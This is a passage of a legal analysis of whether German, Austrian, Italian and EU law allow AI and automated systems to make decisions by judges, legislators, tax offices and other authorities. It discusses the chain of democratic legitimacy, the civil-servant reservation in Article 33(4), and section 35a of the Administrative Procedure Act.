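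How far the law could have stopped them depends on the office. In England, if a mayor had automatically obeyed a chatbot, a court could set aside the mayor's decision in an individual case as a fettering of discretion or an improper delegation. But courts do not normally review why a legislator voted a certain way. Under Article 38 of the German Basic Law, members of the Bundestag are not bound by orders or instructions and are responsible only to their conscience. A member who had promised to follow a chatbot would therefore be free to ignore it, but could also obey it every time.

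Miller and Endacott's proposals partly resemble existing practice, since many legislators already vote as their party tells them. But party leaders are usually politicians whom voters can recognise and remove, while a chatbot may depend on a company that nobody elected. During the Cheyenne campaign OpenAI, whose model powered VIC, acted to shut the chatbot down under its rules against political campaigning. A mayor who had kept Miller's promise would have needed another supplier before making another decision.

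### Why judges are a stricter case

Constitutions tend to protect the office of judge more explicitly than other offices. Article 92 of the German Basic Law vests judicial power "in the judges", and Article 97 makes them independent and subject only to the law. Neither article contains the word "human", but German lawyers generally read that requirement into them. The statute on judges supports this reading, since it requires a judge to be German and to have a legal qualification that normally takes two state examinations. A German judge also could not lawfully make the promise that Miller made to voters, because judges may not follow anyone's instructions in deciding a case, including a software supplier's.

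However, some of what a court issues does not count as judging. In the German payment-order procedure, a creditor files a claim and the court can send the debtor a demand produced entirely by computer, without anyone examining whether the debt exists. A debtor who objects can have a judge decide the dispute, but one who ignores the letters may face an enforceable order. The procedure is lawful and handles large numbers of claims, but it protects debtors only if they understand that they must object.

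Italy's Law 132 of 2025 leaves less to interpretation. Where courts use AI, Article 15 reserves to the magistrate, a term that in Italy covers prosecutors as well as judges, every decision on:

- the interpretation and application of the law;
- the assessment of facts and evidence;
- the adoption of judicial measures.

The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising the courts' work and for administrative tasks. European Union law is less strict about final judicial decisions. The preamble to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, states that final judicial decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble guides interpretation and does not itself impose duties.

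No European state has replaced its judges with software. The magazine Wired reported in 2019 that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims, and the story spread widely, but the Estonian justice ministry later denied it.

The Italian list is useful because it covers the work leading up to a judgment as well as the judgment itself. If a law reserved only the final ruling for judges, a judge could comply by signing whatever the software had drafted. Under Article 15, a judge who adopts a machine's summary of the evidence without opening the file has arguably let the machine assess that evidence, which the law forbids. The parties would have trouble proving this, since the judgment could look the same as if the judge had read the file.

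## Does an algorithm break Germany's chain of democratic legitimacy?

Bremen's state constitution of 1947 contains the sentence "Man outranks technology and machines", as Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note in *Germany* (2026). The Basic Law, Germany's federal constitution, has no such sentence. Lawyers who ask whether it requires human officials usually start from Article 20(2), under which all state authority comes from the people. The people exercise this authority through elections and other votes, and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. Article 79(3) bars constitutional amendments that affect this principle, so if Article 20(2) did require a human being somewhere between the voters and a tax bill, no parliament could waive the requirement.

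### Three strands of legitimacy

German courts and most public lawyers hold that an unbroken chain must connect the people to every official who exercises state authority. A study for the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a trade-union foundation, traces the idea to an unpublished thesis by Roman Herzog, who later became Germany's president. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court from 1983 to 1996, gave the doctrine its best-known form. He separated three strands:

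- Institutional legitimacy comes from the constitution itself, which sets up an executive beside the legislature and the courts and gives it work to do.
- Personal legitimacy comes from appointments. Each official owes the post to someone closer to parliament, up to a minister who answers to parliament directly.
- Substantive legitimacy comes from the content of decisions. Officials apply statutes that parliament has passed and follow instructions from their superiors.

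The institutional strand rarely settles a dispute, since every tax office has it to the same extent. The other two can partly offset each other. Becker, in *The Principle of Democracy*, gives the example of an official many appointments away from parliament. A detailed statute that leaves little discretion can make up for that distance. But neither strand can fully replace the other, and together they must reach what the Constitutional Court calls a certain level of legitimacy, which varies with the task.

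Becker also explains that the requirement covers internal acts that prepare a binding decision, as well as the decision itself. An AI-generated risk score or draft that shapes a tax bill therefore arguably needs its own legitimacy, so an official's signature at the end may not be enough.

### How the Constitutional Court tightened and loosened the chain

On 31 October 1990 the Court struck down a Schleswig-Holstein law that would have let some foreign residents vote in local elections. It read "the people" in Article 20(2) as the German people, according to a committee report of the Bremische Bürgerschaft, Bremen's parliament. A legislature that wanted the electorate to match the governed population could make naturalisation easier, according to a submission to the Landtag NRW, the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia. In a companion case from Hamburg, the Court added that the effectiveness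 of the legitimacy matters, not its form.

The 1990 ruling limits whose approval can make the state's use of software legitimate. In SOCAI's *Conditions for legitimate use of machine learning tools in democratic administrative proceedings*, researchers at the University of Würzburg ask whether public approval could legitimize the state's use of machine learning tools. Under the ruling, even a Danish resident who has paid German taxes for thirty years is not a source of state authority, so a survey of satisfied users can hardly be one. Approval would have to come through elections and parliament.

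The next ruling concerned public employees. *Personalvertretungsrecht zwischen Demokratie- und Rechtsstaatsprinzip*, a thesis on the Court's staff-representation cases, covers a 1959 decision on Bremen's law and the 1995 decision on Schleswig-Holstein's. In 1995 the Court sorted decisions by how much they affected an office's public task. As Becker summarises it, staff could have a large say in internal workplace matters, as long as a properly appointed official could intervene. If an internal matter also affected the public task, such an official had to make the final decision. If a decision mainly concerned the public task, staff could only give non-binding advice.

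A tax assessment belongs in the last group. If the Court treated software like a staff council, the software could recommend an assessment but never issue one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Court was protecting ministers from people who had interests of their own and could block a policy. Tax software has no such interests, and the ministry can rewrite it.

In 2002 the Court relaxed the doctrine. North Rhine-Westphalia had handed water management around the rivers Emscher and Lippe to two public associations, whose members included towns and private companies, and had later given their workers a third of the seats on the governing boards. No line of appointments ran from parliament to these boards. The Court accepted them anyway, holding that the principle of democracy applies strictly to state and municipal administration but allows other arrangements elsewhere. It saw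 self-government by the people concerned as a complement to democracy.

Becker thought the Court was wrong. He argued that neither the associations' members nor their workers are "the people", and that the Court had confused a political ideal of participation with a legal rule about where authority comes from. In his view, the Basic Law tolerates such associations because its drafters knew of them and kept them, but this does not justify adding workers to the boards.

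The 2002 decision gives defenders of automation some support, since it shows that public power can be lawful without a complete line of appointments. But that exception does not apply to a tax office, which is part of the ordinary state administration. It would not clearly justify automation in a chamber of commerce either, because the Court allowed the exception so that the people affected could take part, and software does not help them do so.

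### One tax assessment, link by link

Suppose a music teacher in Hanover deducts the cost of a room at home, which the law allows only if the room is the centre of all her professional work. A tax official reads her return and refuses the deduction. The personal strand reaches this official in five steps:

1. Voters in Lower Saxony elect the state parliament.
2. The parliament elects a minister-president, who appoints a finance minister.
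3. The finance minister's department appoints the head of the tax office.
4. The administration appoints the official, and the head of the office puts her in charge of the teacher's file.
5. The official issues the assessment.

The substantive strand starts with a different electorate, the voters of all Germany, who elect the Bundestag. The Bundestag passed the Income Tax Act, and the federal finance ministry issues guidance on applying it. The official's superiors in Lower Saxony can add instructions or correct her mistakes.

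Section 155(4) of the tax code already lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by automated means, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, a return can reach an official in three ways: the office's risk-management software may flag it, staff may pick it for a random check, or the taxpayer may ask for an official in a special section of the form.

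| Link | What the chain loses when software decides | What could compensate |
|---|---|---|
| Voters to parliament | Nothing directly | No compensation needed |
| Parliament to minister | The minister may be unable to explain an assessment | Records and audits that parliament can demand |
| Minister to head of office | Instructions no longer go to an official who has a duty to report doubts about their legality | Officials who check each instruction and its translation into code |
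| Head of office to official | The appointment disappears, because an office buys or commissions software | A named official who approves the system and can switch it off |
| Official to taxpayer | Nobody considers whether this room is the centre of this teacher's work | A more precise statute, referral to an official, and a right to object |

The algorithm mostly damages the chain of legitimacy near the bottom. The upper links remain formally intact, but they provide less legitimacy if the people who hold these posts learn nothing about how the system behaves. Random checks help because they show the head of the office how often the software gets ordinary returns wrong. The risk-management software protects the teacher less than it seems to, because its criteria are confidential and she can't tell whether it should have sent her return to an official. It is safer for her to request an official's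 review herself, provided she notices the box for doing so.

### Can software be a link?

The simplest argument against automated decisions is that the line of appointments must reach whoever decides, and nobody appoints a machine. Software therefore has no personal legitimacy. Because substantive legitimacy cannot entirely replace personal legitimacy, even a perfectly precise statute would not make the software's decisions legitimate. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German legal scholar Christoph Engel describes a similar requirement that only officials who owe their posts to a government chosen by parliament may exercise sovereign powers. He adds that constitutional practice allows some exceptions, for instance for private bodies with superior expertise, but that each needs an explicit justification.

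Some German lawyers have doubted whether a fully automated decision is an administrative act at all, because no human forms the intention behind it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report the reply that German law already treats some permits as granted once an authority has let a deadline pass, although nobody decided to grant them. Lawyers also classify a traffic light as issuing a general order to drivers. These examples show that the law doesn't require a new human intention in each case, but not that it can do without human control, since a legislature set the deadline and an authority chose how the traffic light works.

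This suggests a second position, that software is only a tool and the head of the authority, a human being, remains the last link in the chain of appointments. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer do not describe software as a tool, but they hold that a fully automated act is undoubtedly an exercise of state power and that it must stay connected to the people. In their view, this requires a close connection between binding decisions, control, and rights to instruct and supervise.

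The tool argument risks justifying any use of software, because every authority has a head. The Court's insistence on effectiveness in the Hamburg case limits the argument. The head of the Hanover tax office must be able to find out what the software does, change it and stop it, because if she could do none of these things, she would be responsible for the assessments in name only.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the kind of software. A fixed-rule system can strengthen the substantive strand of legitimacy because it applies the ministry's reading of the law identically in every case, whereas human officials forget instructions and disagree about what they mean. One correction to the system also fixes every later assessment.

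A learning system can weaken both strands of democratic legitimacy. Parliament's statute shapes the system's results only indirectly, through the past assessments it learned from, and the head of the office can hardly supervise a system whose results she cannot explain. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer argue that opaque adaptive systems conflict with the rule of law, which requires the state to act predictably, and that such systems must not even partially undermine the legislature's central position. The statutory limits on fully automated decisions, such as section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, are also best suited to systems that apply fixed rules.

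Language models complicate this division because officials can instruct them in ordinary German, which may restore something like the link between a superior and a subordinate. But the models also have values of their own. Engel and colleagues tested four leading models on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people by sacrificing one. In two of the three versions, Claude was very hesitant to intervene, while the other three models readily sacrificed one life for many. Such differences could matter in tax offices, which may waive a debt that it would be unfair to collect. Models trained in different ways may differ on what counts as unfair. Engel would worry less about these undisclosed values if legislators could make a model reason by standards they set.

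In *AI, Democracy, and the Law* (2019), the German legal scholar Christian Djeffal gives no yes-or-no answer, but points out that German courts have often allowed transfers of power as long as something restored the democratic balance. In its 2009 Lisbon judgment, the Constitutional Court let Germany transfer powers to the European Union on condition that the German parliament gained ways to influence European politics. In 2016, the constitutional court of Baden-Württemberg let a university president take over powers from the professors, provided that the president became accountable to them, in practice through an election.

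Djeffal would ask the same of AI. A system should be changeable, and the people it affects should be able to understand it and the choices behind it. This approach is more useful than the argument from appointments because a ministry can act on it. It is also easier to abuse, because a ministry might publish a web page explaining the system to taxpayers and claim that this restores the balance. That would give taxpayers much less power than the professors gained with a vote that could remove a president.

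### Where software firms enter the chain

As with Anna Reed's hardship clause, programmers have to decide what a vague phrase means. They might measure the centre of the teacher's professional work by hours spent in the room or by income earned there. The Income Tax Act does not specify which measure to use. In another example, from Djeffal, someone has to decide whether an algorithm that assigns children to schools should aim for the shortest journey, the safest journey or a good social mix.

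In *Decision-making power and responsibility in an automated administration* (2024), Charlotte Langer, a public lawyer at Leipzig University, applies the principle of non-delegation to this problem. Langer explains that the principle limits how far the state may delegate decisions that affect citizens' rights, so that the government stays accountable and people can contest its decisions and have them reviewed. Automation delegates such decisions both to the companies that develop the software and to the algorithms themselves. Langer suggests ways for public authorities to satisfy the rule of law while keeping the benefits of automation.

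Her point about companies is stronger, because software engineers plainly make decisions and no minister appointed them, whereas lawyers can argue about whether an algorithm decides anything. Private firms already supply German authorities. The start-up Aleph Alpha developed F13, which helps officials in Baden-Württemberg search and draft documents, and Hesse passed a law that allows its police to analyse data on platforms made by the American company Palantir.

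Public development avoids some of this but creates another problem. Under a principle called "one for all", one German state develops a digital service and others use it for a fee. A resident of Bremen may then receive a decision from software whose details were decided by officials in another state, whose government she could not vote for. Bremen's ministers can restore the chain of legitimacy by reviewing the code and adopting it as their own, which they also need to do with a private supplier's product.

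### Austria's chain of command

Austrian lawyers approach the question through hierarchy. Under Article 20(1) of Austria's constitution, administrative organs (the persons or bodies through which the state acts) generally have to follow their superiors' instructions and are responsible to them. In *Muss es ein Mensch sein?* ("Must it be a human being?", 2024), Alexandra Kunesch asks whether an AI system could be such an organ.

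Kunesch thinks developers could train an AI system to obey orders and even to refuse an order that would break criminal law, as Austrian officials must. She thinks it could also answer questions about its decisions, at least to some extent. But an organ must also take responsibility, which may mean facing discipline or losing the post, and she finds that this does not fit machines. Austria's state liability rules are another obstacle, because the state pays for damage that its organs cause through fault. Kunesch considers this obstacle smaller, since courts usually ask whether an organ met an objective standard of care.

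In rulings of 1980 and 1987, the Austrian Constitutional Court allowed largely automated administrative procedures as long as the decision originated in the will of the competent organ, which had to have a decisive influence on it. But in 1987 it also held that a valid decision needs no signature and need not even originate in an actual process in a particular person's mind. "Will" here seems to mean that the law can attribute the decision to someone who was able to control it.

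Kunesch reads these cases as assuming that state organs are human, and concludes that the constitution generally reserves official decisions for human beings. An entire administrative procedure may still run automatically if an authority can influence the process and the law attributes the result to it. It may be enough for an official to start the process. Judges have less freedom to automate because the constitution expects them to decide each case by their own will.

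Kunesch also considers whether it might be enough for the people at the top to be human if AI systems could one day run a procedure by themselves while following instructions. Austria's constitution sets personal conditions such as age and citizenship mainly for the highest posts. She admits that fitting AI into rules made for people feels artificial, and suggests that the legislature may need to write new ones. Under such an arrangement, the chain of command would remain unbroken even if it ran through very few people.

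### Was there ever a chain?

A sceptic may reply that the chain of legitimacy was always partly a fiction, so software cannot break it. The music teacher never had real influence over who read her tax return. Engel calls the channel between voters and politicians "highly indirect", and voters' influence on individual decisions is more indirect still. A single vote almost never decides an election, and no voter can verify what her vote achieved. The legal scholar Anika Klafki makes the related point in *Patterns of Legitimacy* (2024) that public lawyers usually construct legitimacy from legal ties, hierarchies and rights of control, and can overlook shifts in who actually holds power.

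The objection is right that individual voters do not steer officials, but the doctrine instead requires that someone the voters can remove be able to correct officials. This can be checked, for example by finding out whether a ministry can change how a tax office treats home offices and whether parliament can get an answer when it asks. Where such control no longer works in practice, the Court's test of effectiveness is a reason to restore it before automating anything.

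An experiment by Engel and colleagues suggests why few people might notice if the chain did break. Participants earned money through a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to charitable causes from a list of ten. They could pay to have a say in the choice instead of leaving it to chance. They were willing to pay more for greater influence, and they paid their tax more honestly when they had it. But most participants believed, correctly, that the others would choose causes acceptable to them. Engel and colleagues concluded that people wanted influence mainly to get the results they liked.

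The finding comes from a laboratory experiment on choosing charities, so it may not apply to government. If it does, taxpayers may be content with software that assesses their taxes correctly, even after ministers have lost the ability to change it. They would discover the loss only when they elected a government that wanted a different result.

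## Which German powers are reserved to career civil servants, and does that limit automation?

The chain of legitimacy concerns where officials get their powers, and Article 33(4) of the Basic Law adds a condition about the officials themselves. The state must, as a rule, entrust the regular exercise of sovereign powers to public servants who stand in a relationship of service and loyalty under public law. In practice these are the *Beamte*, Germany's career civil servants. The drafters of 1949 were choosing between civil servants and staff on ordinary contracts, so the text does not settle whether a computer may replace both.

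### What the loyalty bond secures

Most German public employees have an employment contract, their unions negotiate their pay, and they may strike. A career civil servant (Beamter) is instead appointed by certificate, normally for life after a probationary period, and swears an oath to uphold the Basic Law. Parliament sets the pay of Beamte by statute, and they may not strike. They must serve the whole people rather than a party. They are personally responsible for the legality of what they do, and they must tell their superiors if they doubt that an order is lawful.

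The state can dismiss a Beamter (career civil servant) for misconduct only after a formal disciplinary procedure. A Beamter therefore risks less by objecting to an unlawful instruction than someone on a fixed-term contract does.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 January 2012* describes the aim as "qualified, loyal and law-abiding performance" of sovereign tasks. Beamte owe this loyalty to the state and its laws, regardless of who is minister. Part of the article's purpose is to protect citizens whose rights an official may restrict, so a citizen who challenges such a restriction can argue that a civil servant should have imposed it. The Court said the article does not exist to serve the interests of current or aspiring civil servants.

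### Nurses with the power to seclude a patient

An offender detained for psychiatric treatment in a forensic hospital at Haina, in Hesse, argued that only a public authority could have ordered and carried out his seclusion. Nurses had forced him into seclusion after an aggressive outburst in April 2008 and told the doctor on duty afterwards. The nurses worked for a non-profit company, because Hesse had passed a law in 2007 that let it turn its forensic hospitals into companies.

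Hesse would have had an easy answer if Article 33(4) applied only to the state's own bodies, as a minority of scholars believed. The Court rejected this view, since the state could then escape the article by handing its powers to a company. It went on to interpret the wording:

- "Sovereign powers" include at least every power to restrict someone's liberty by command or force. The Court left open how much further the term goes.
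- Whether someone exercises a power "on a regular basis" depends on how long they hold it, however rarely they use it. The drafters wanted to leave out functions that would soon disappear, such as those of the food agencies of the time.
- "As a rule" permits exceptions, but they must not become so common that they turn into the normal case, and each needs a specific reason that fits the purpose of allowing exceptions.

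In the drafting debates, examples of possible exceptions included state businesses, municipal services and welfare. The Court inferred that exceptions are meant for work where civil service safeguards are unnecessary or a poor fit. Saving money is not enough by itself, because a government could give that reason for almost any task. Exceptions are also harder to justify the more deeply the work affects people's fundamental rights.

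The nurses were a difficult case under these standards. The Court counted detaining offenders among the state's core functions, and it refused to excuse the arrangement because nurses spend most of their time on care. It still dismissed the complaint. Running forensic wards together with ordinary psychiatric hospitals made it easier to recruit and train staff, and most patients needed ordinary psychiatric care before and after detention. A public welfare agency wholly owned the companies, so no private shareholders would profit from longer stays or cheaper treatment.

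The Court also relied on who had authority within the hospitals. The head of each hospital remained an employee of the public agency, took no instructions from the company on matters within the head's responsibility, and could veto hires. Decisions that involved discretion and restricted patients' rights generally belonged to the head and other senior doctors. Nurses could order seclusion only provisionally, when danger was imminent, and had to inform the head without delay.

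None of this required a Beamter. The agency's staff in the six hospitals were twenty salaried doctors and a psychologist, and Hesse had largely stopped using civil servants in such posts long before it created the companies. So the Court accepted staff without the special bond of loyalty, even on a locked ward, as long as publicly appointed people stayed in control. Lower Saxony's constitutional court, the Niedersächsischer Staatsgerichtshof, had required more. Its *Urteil vom 05.12.2008* (2008) held that the staff of private hospital operators could not restrict patients' rights unless a state authority had appointed them.

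### Leased staff behind the speed camera

The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt was stricter in a case over a €10 fine. In August 2018 a driver in Hesse passed a speed camera at 56 km/h where the limit was 50. A private company employed the man who operated the camera and signed the record, and leased him to the municipality for €23.58 an hour. A district administrator had appointed him a municipal police officer, and the company handed him the certificate of appointment.

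A local court acquitted the driver, and the prosecutors appealed. On 6 November 2019, the Frankfurt court described the monitoring of moving traffic as a core task of the state that follows from its monopoly on force and that only people in a relationship of loyalty to the state may carry out (decision reproduced in the traffic-law journal Verkehrsjurist, 2019). It held that the leasing was unlawful, the appointment was void and the measurement could not be used as evidence (summarised in Verkehrsrecht aktuell, *Verkehrsüberwachung durch private Dienstleister*, 2020).

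The judges reasoned that the state takes its power to punish from the population and cannot simply pass it on to a subcontractor. To delegate such a power, an authority needs an act of parliament that specifies what is delegated, why, how, and under whose control. No such act existed for traffic enforcement. The court also thought that some tasks are so central that the state cannot in principle transfer them, and it named justice, the police and the tax administration. The tax example is awkward for the view that automation amounts to a transfer, because German tax offices already issue assessments without an official.

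On 3 January 2020 the same court applied its reasoning to parking enforcement. The city of Frankfurt had sent leased workers in police uniforms to issue parking tickets. It argued that they were fully integrated into its administration and that a regional authority had appointed them. The court replied that a leased worker does not become a member of the city's staff, and that the uniforms had created a deceptive appearance of legality. Hesse then ordered its towns to stop using leased workers for parking control, revoke their appointments and drop pending cases that rested on their reports, according to the government's answer to a parliamentary question (Rahn, 2020, *Überwachung von Parkverstößen durch private Dienstleister*). A survey in January 2020 had found about 210 such jobs, some of which had already ended.

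Bavarian courts disagree. Eight days before the speed camera decision, the highest Bavarian court had confirmed that leased workers can count as an authority's own staff if they work inside it and follow its instructions. The state's guidelines, in Gesetze Bayern's *Zusätzliche Bestimmungen für die kommunale Überwachung der zulässigen Höchstgeschwindigkeit von Fahrzeugen*, even let a private firm supply the camera operators and evaluate the film, subject to conditions.

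Frankfurt responded by creating new posts for parking control, according to city councillor Nagel's question *Stellen Verkehrsüberwachung* (2023). Elsewhere in Hesse, nearly all the towns made it easy for their leased workers to become ordinary municipal employees, left-wing councillors in the Stadtverordnetenversammlung Wiesbaden said in their motion *Übernahme der bislang in Leiharbeit tätigen Verkehrspolizist\*innen* (2020). Workers could apparently meet the court's demand for loyalty under a municipal employment contract, without becoming Beamte (career civil servants).

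### Does software take over a power?

German courts have apparently not ruled on how Article 33(4) applies to software, but Hesse's speed cameras show how the question arises. A July 2025 decree (Polizei Hessen, 2025) allows private firms to supply the devices if their pay does not depend on the results. Only the authority's own staff may evaluate the recorded cases and decide whether and how to pursue an offence. Frankfurt's speed unit also uses two measuring trailers that can run almost autonomously, according to the police union GdP's page *GK Gruppe*. A trailer may therefore do roadside work that a leased worker may not. It has not obviously taken over a sovereign power, though, because it measures a speed and an official decides what to do about it.

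If the software also evaluated the pictures and sent out the fines, that would breach the wording of the decree, but the constitutional question depends on whether anybody has "entrusted" a power to the software. German lawyers were debating a similar question when the first mainframes arrived. Guckelberger's *E-Government* recounts that in 1959 Karl Zeidler divided automated decisions into a legal part and a technical part, and classed the technical part as a kind of factory product. Hans Peter Bull replied in 1964 that the whole decision belongs to the administration, because the administration programmed the machine beforehand. If Bull is right, officials exercise the power when they write or approve the program, and they entrust none of it to the software.

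Djeffal takes a similar view of modern AI. In his chapter in *Die Digitalisierung der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, edited by Kohtamäki and Peuker (2023), he writes that the law must attribute whatever a system does to a public authority. Existing practice gives this view some support. Motorway control systems already change speed limits automatically, and those limits bind every driver. Djeffal reports that lawyers generally accept these systems.

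But attribution alone cannot satisfy Article 33(4). A public authority issued the €10 fine, yet the Frankfurt court still asked who had held the camera. The Constitutional Court asked about the nurses' status even though a ministry supervised their employer. In both cases the responsible authority was easy to identify, and the dispute was about the people who acted for it.

A better defence of software is that the loyalty bond guards against human weaknesses that software lacks. A warden on a private payroll may try to please his employer, and contract staff may strike, but a program does neither. Its supplier, however, has commercial interests, controls the updates and may be able to withdraw the product. The leased camera operator is therefore a closer parallel for a program that a town rents from a company than for one that the finance ministry's own staff wrote.

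The hospital case suggests a workable test for rented software. The Court allowed outside nurses to use coercive powers because publicly appointed managers could instruct them, made the discretionary decisions and learned at once when the nurses had used force. Software could meet the same conditions if public staff set its rules, take over cases that need judgement and promptly learn what it has done. The Frankfurt judges would probably also want an act of parliament that sets out these conditions.

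### Must some civil servants remain?

Article 33(4) can be read narrowly or broadly, and the two readings lead to opposite results when no human takes part in a decision. On the narrow reading, the article only regulates which kind of person does the work. It stops the state from giving the work of a career civil servant (Beamter) to a contractor, but it does not apply if the work no longer needs a person. On the broad reading, it guarantees that civil servants will continue to exercise sovereign powers, so the state may not replace them with automated systems.

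The Federal Constitutional Court's wording favours the broad reading. It said that the article guarantees the professional civil service "a minimum field of operation", a phrase with support in several leading commentaries. The court applied the article to private companies because the guarantee would be worthless if the state could outsource all the work in that field. The same reasoning applies if the state could automate all of it.

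However, a field of operation is a range of tasks, and the Court did not specify how many people must perform them. One Beamter who supervises a system that issues a million tax assessments arguably keeps that field in the hands of the civil service. The civil servants whom the system replaced probably could not challenge it under the article, since the article does not protect their personal interests. A legislature that wanted a minimum number of staff would have to write one into law.

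Scholars of the civil service are still deciding how much of this change to welcome. The title of J. Lorse's 2021 article in a civil-service law journal asked whether lawyers were building windmills or walls in response to AI, an allusion to a saying about the wind of change. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, who cite Lorse, expect automation to free civil servants for unusual cases that need judgement and empathy. They call the resulting job "process manager", a term they take from Mario Martini, another German public lawyer. They also warn of automation bias. A process manager who just followed the algorithm would still be a Beamter, with an oath and a pension, but the loyalty bond would no longer protect anyone, because it works only through a person who examines the case.

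### The exception in "as a rule"

Even on the broad reading, a government can argue that its software falls under the permitted exceptions. It cannot rely on lower cost alone, for the reason the Court gave about cheaper staff. But it may show that civil servants in a particular field add unusually little protection for what they cost. The legislature has some latitude in judging this.

Routine tax assessments are a good candidate for automation. Many of them apply fixed rates to figures that employers have already reported, so a clerk's loyalty rarely affects the result. Djeffal adds that German tax offices could decide impartially and within a reasonable time only once they had automated risk management. That reason is specific to mass procedures. The case for automating the use of force is much weaker. Schleswig-Holstein ruled out the most serious cases in a 2022 statute that bars AI from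 using direct force against people's lives or bodies in administrative enforcement.

The rule that exceptions must not become the normal case is harder to apply. Djeffal cites a federal government list of 78 AI applications in federal administration, of which only about 10% aimed at full automation. That low share does not establish that full automation is exceptional, because the states carry out most administrative work in Germany and a single application can decide more cases than all the others combined. In income tax, for example, software could make most assessments yet exercise only a few of the powers that tax officials hold, so whether it is the exception depends on whether one counts assessments or powers.

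The Court conceded in 2012 that any basis for such a count is somewhat arbitrary. Each ministry can therefore defend its own system with a specific and perhaps convincing reason, and no one is required to count all the systems together.

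## When may a machine decide alone in Germany, Austria and France?

The German constitution leaves legislatures considerable room to automate, so an authority that wants to decide without an official usually needs permission under an ordinary statute. That permission depends mainly on the kind of decision in Germany and more on the kind of algorithm in France. Austria's parliament adopted rules in autumn 2026 that take account of both.

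### Germany's general rule and its looser relatives

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on 1 January 2017 according to Ludwigs and Velling, permits full automation only where a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority therefore cannot authorise itself by internal memo. *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows public broadcasters to fully automate fee notices, with the same exclusions for discretion and margin of assessment. Fee notices suit automation because a household owes the fee whether or not anyone there watches television, so an official would have little to weigh.

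German officials rarely have a margin of assessment. Statutes contain many vague terms, but a German court normally decides for itself whether an official applied such a term correctly. Judges accept the authority's own evaluation, within limits, only in special fields such as examination marks or appraisals of civil servants. When the music teacher in Hanover wanted to deduct her home office, the tax office had to decide whether the room was the centre of her professional work. That question was hard, but the tax office had no margin of assessment because a tax court would answer it afresh. Section 35a bars software from making choices that the law leaves to officials, but it does not bar software from deciding a question merely because it is hard.

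Tax offices and social security authorities work under looser rules. Section 155(4) of the tax code lets software issue an assessment unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case, and it does not expressly bar the software from exercising discretion. Finance ministries may also issue general instructions requiring the software to attach conditions to an assessment. The section treats the authority's intention as fully formed when the computer finishes processing, which answers the old objection that nobody forms the intention behind an automated decision.

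Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code covers social security decisions in general, so an authority needs no separate permission for each benefit. Here too, software may decide unless there is a reason to involve an official. This rule is surprisingly loose, since benefit claims often involve hardship. The bar on automating discretionary decisions may still apply indirectly, because the need to weigh someone's circumstances is a good reason to involve an official. But someone has to notice that reason, and in an automated procedure the software usually sorts the cases.

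To reduce this risk, German law requires authorities to consider facts that matter to the individual case and that the automated procedure would miss. A text from the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state's parliament, adds this duty and a copy of section 35a to the state's procedure act. To comply, an authority needs at least a free-text box for applicants and a person or system able to understand what they write.

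### A tax assessment that passes and a residence permit that fails

Suppose a warehouse worker in Kassel earned €42,000 in 2025, which his employer reported electronically. He drove 15 kilometres to work on 220 days. The law allowed him €0.30 for each kilometre of the one-way distance, so he could claim 15 × 220 × €0.30 = €990 for commuting. He had no other work expenses. Employees may deduct a flat €1,230 if their actual expenses are lower, so the software deducts €1,230, leaving €40,770. It then subtracts his insurance contributions and other allowances and applies the tax rate.

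Each step of the tax assessment has one correct result, and the tax office may not charge the taxpayer less out of sympathy. The assessment falls under the tax code, but it would also meet the stricter test of section 35a, because a statute permits automation and the office has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

Suppose a Peruvian student in Germany has dropped out of her course and is halfway through cancer treatment when her residence permit is about to expire. Under section 25(4) of the Residence Act, the authority "may" extend a permit if special circumstances would make leaving Germany an exceptional hardship. Whether her situation amounts to exceptional hardship is a legal question that a court can review in full. If it does, the word "may" gives the authority discretion over whether to extend her permit, so the decision cannot be fully automated. Software may still check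 her documents and draft a letter, but an official has to decide.

The bar applies even if the computer could only approve applications, which is hard to justify. The student needs protection from a refusal that overlooks her illness, but an automatic extension would harm her very little. Section 35a is also only an ordinary statute, so the Bundestag could allow automated residence decisions in a later law, as long as that law respected the constitution.

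### Can a settled practice remove discretion?

Many authorities use their discretion in the same way for years. If a town has waived a fee for every full-time student since 2015, the constitutional guarantee of equality normally obliges it to waive the fee for the next one. German lawyers also speak of a "reduction of discretion to zero" when the circumstances leave only one lawful outcome. Defenders of automation infer that software can take over once practice has become a rule, because an official no longer has a choice to make.

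In Austria, the government's notes on its 2026 bill, Parlament Österreich's *Erläuterungen*, cite Denk and also Mayrhofer and Parycek for the similar view that software may take discretionary decisions if the administration can fix in advance, by regulation or decree, how it will use its discretion. According to the notes, this is most plausible for decisions with a simple structure.

The argument's weakness is that a practice binds an authority only in typical cases. Someone has to establish that the next student's case is typical before applying the practice to her, and much of the purpose of discretion is to allow that judgment. Whether discretion is reduced to zero likewise depends on the facts of the individual case, so an authority cannot declare it in advance for a whole class. An authority that uses software to treat every applicant as typical also makes the error that English lawyers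 call fettering discretion.

Section 35a excludes automation where discretion exists, and a statute that uses the word "may" still grants discretion, no matter how predictably officials use it. A legislature that approves of the practice can change "may" to "must" and list the exceptions. Parliament then makes the choice. If a town instead automates its usual practice, its officials may stop noticing the cases that would once have led them to change it.

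### State laws on AI

Schleswig-Holstein has gone furthest among the German states. Its 2022 statute on data-driven technology, the IT-Einsatz-Gesetz (ITEG), bans using AI for force against people and requires authorities to assign each system to one of three levels. A lawyer's slides in NEGZ's *Art. 22 DSGVO als Show-Stopper für KI in der Verwaltung* describe these as assistance, delegation and autonomous decision. The higher the level, the more an authority must do to control the system, such as training staff and assessing the consequences before first use.

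A human must take over when a case has special circumstances, when the system reports a fault or cannot proceed, or when it works correctly in a formal sense but its results defeat their purpose. The last condition is unusual and valuable because it covers a system that works as specified but still rejects people the law was meant to help. Staff must be able to switch the system off and do the work themselves, which keeps an authority from depending entirely on one product.

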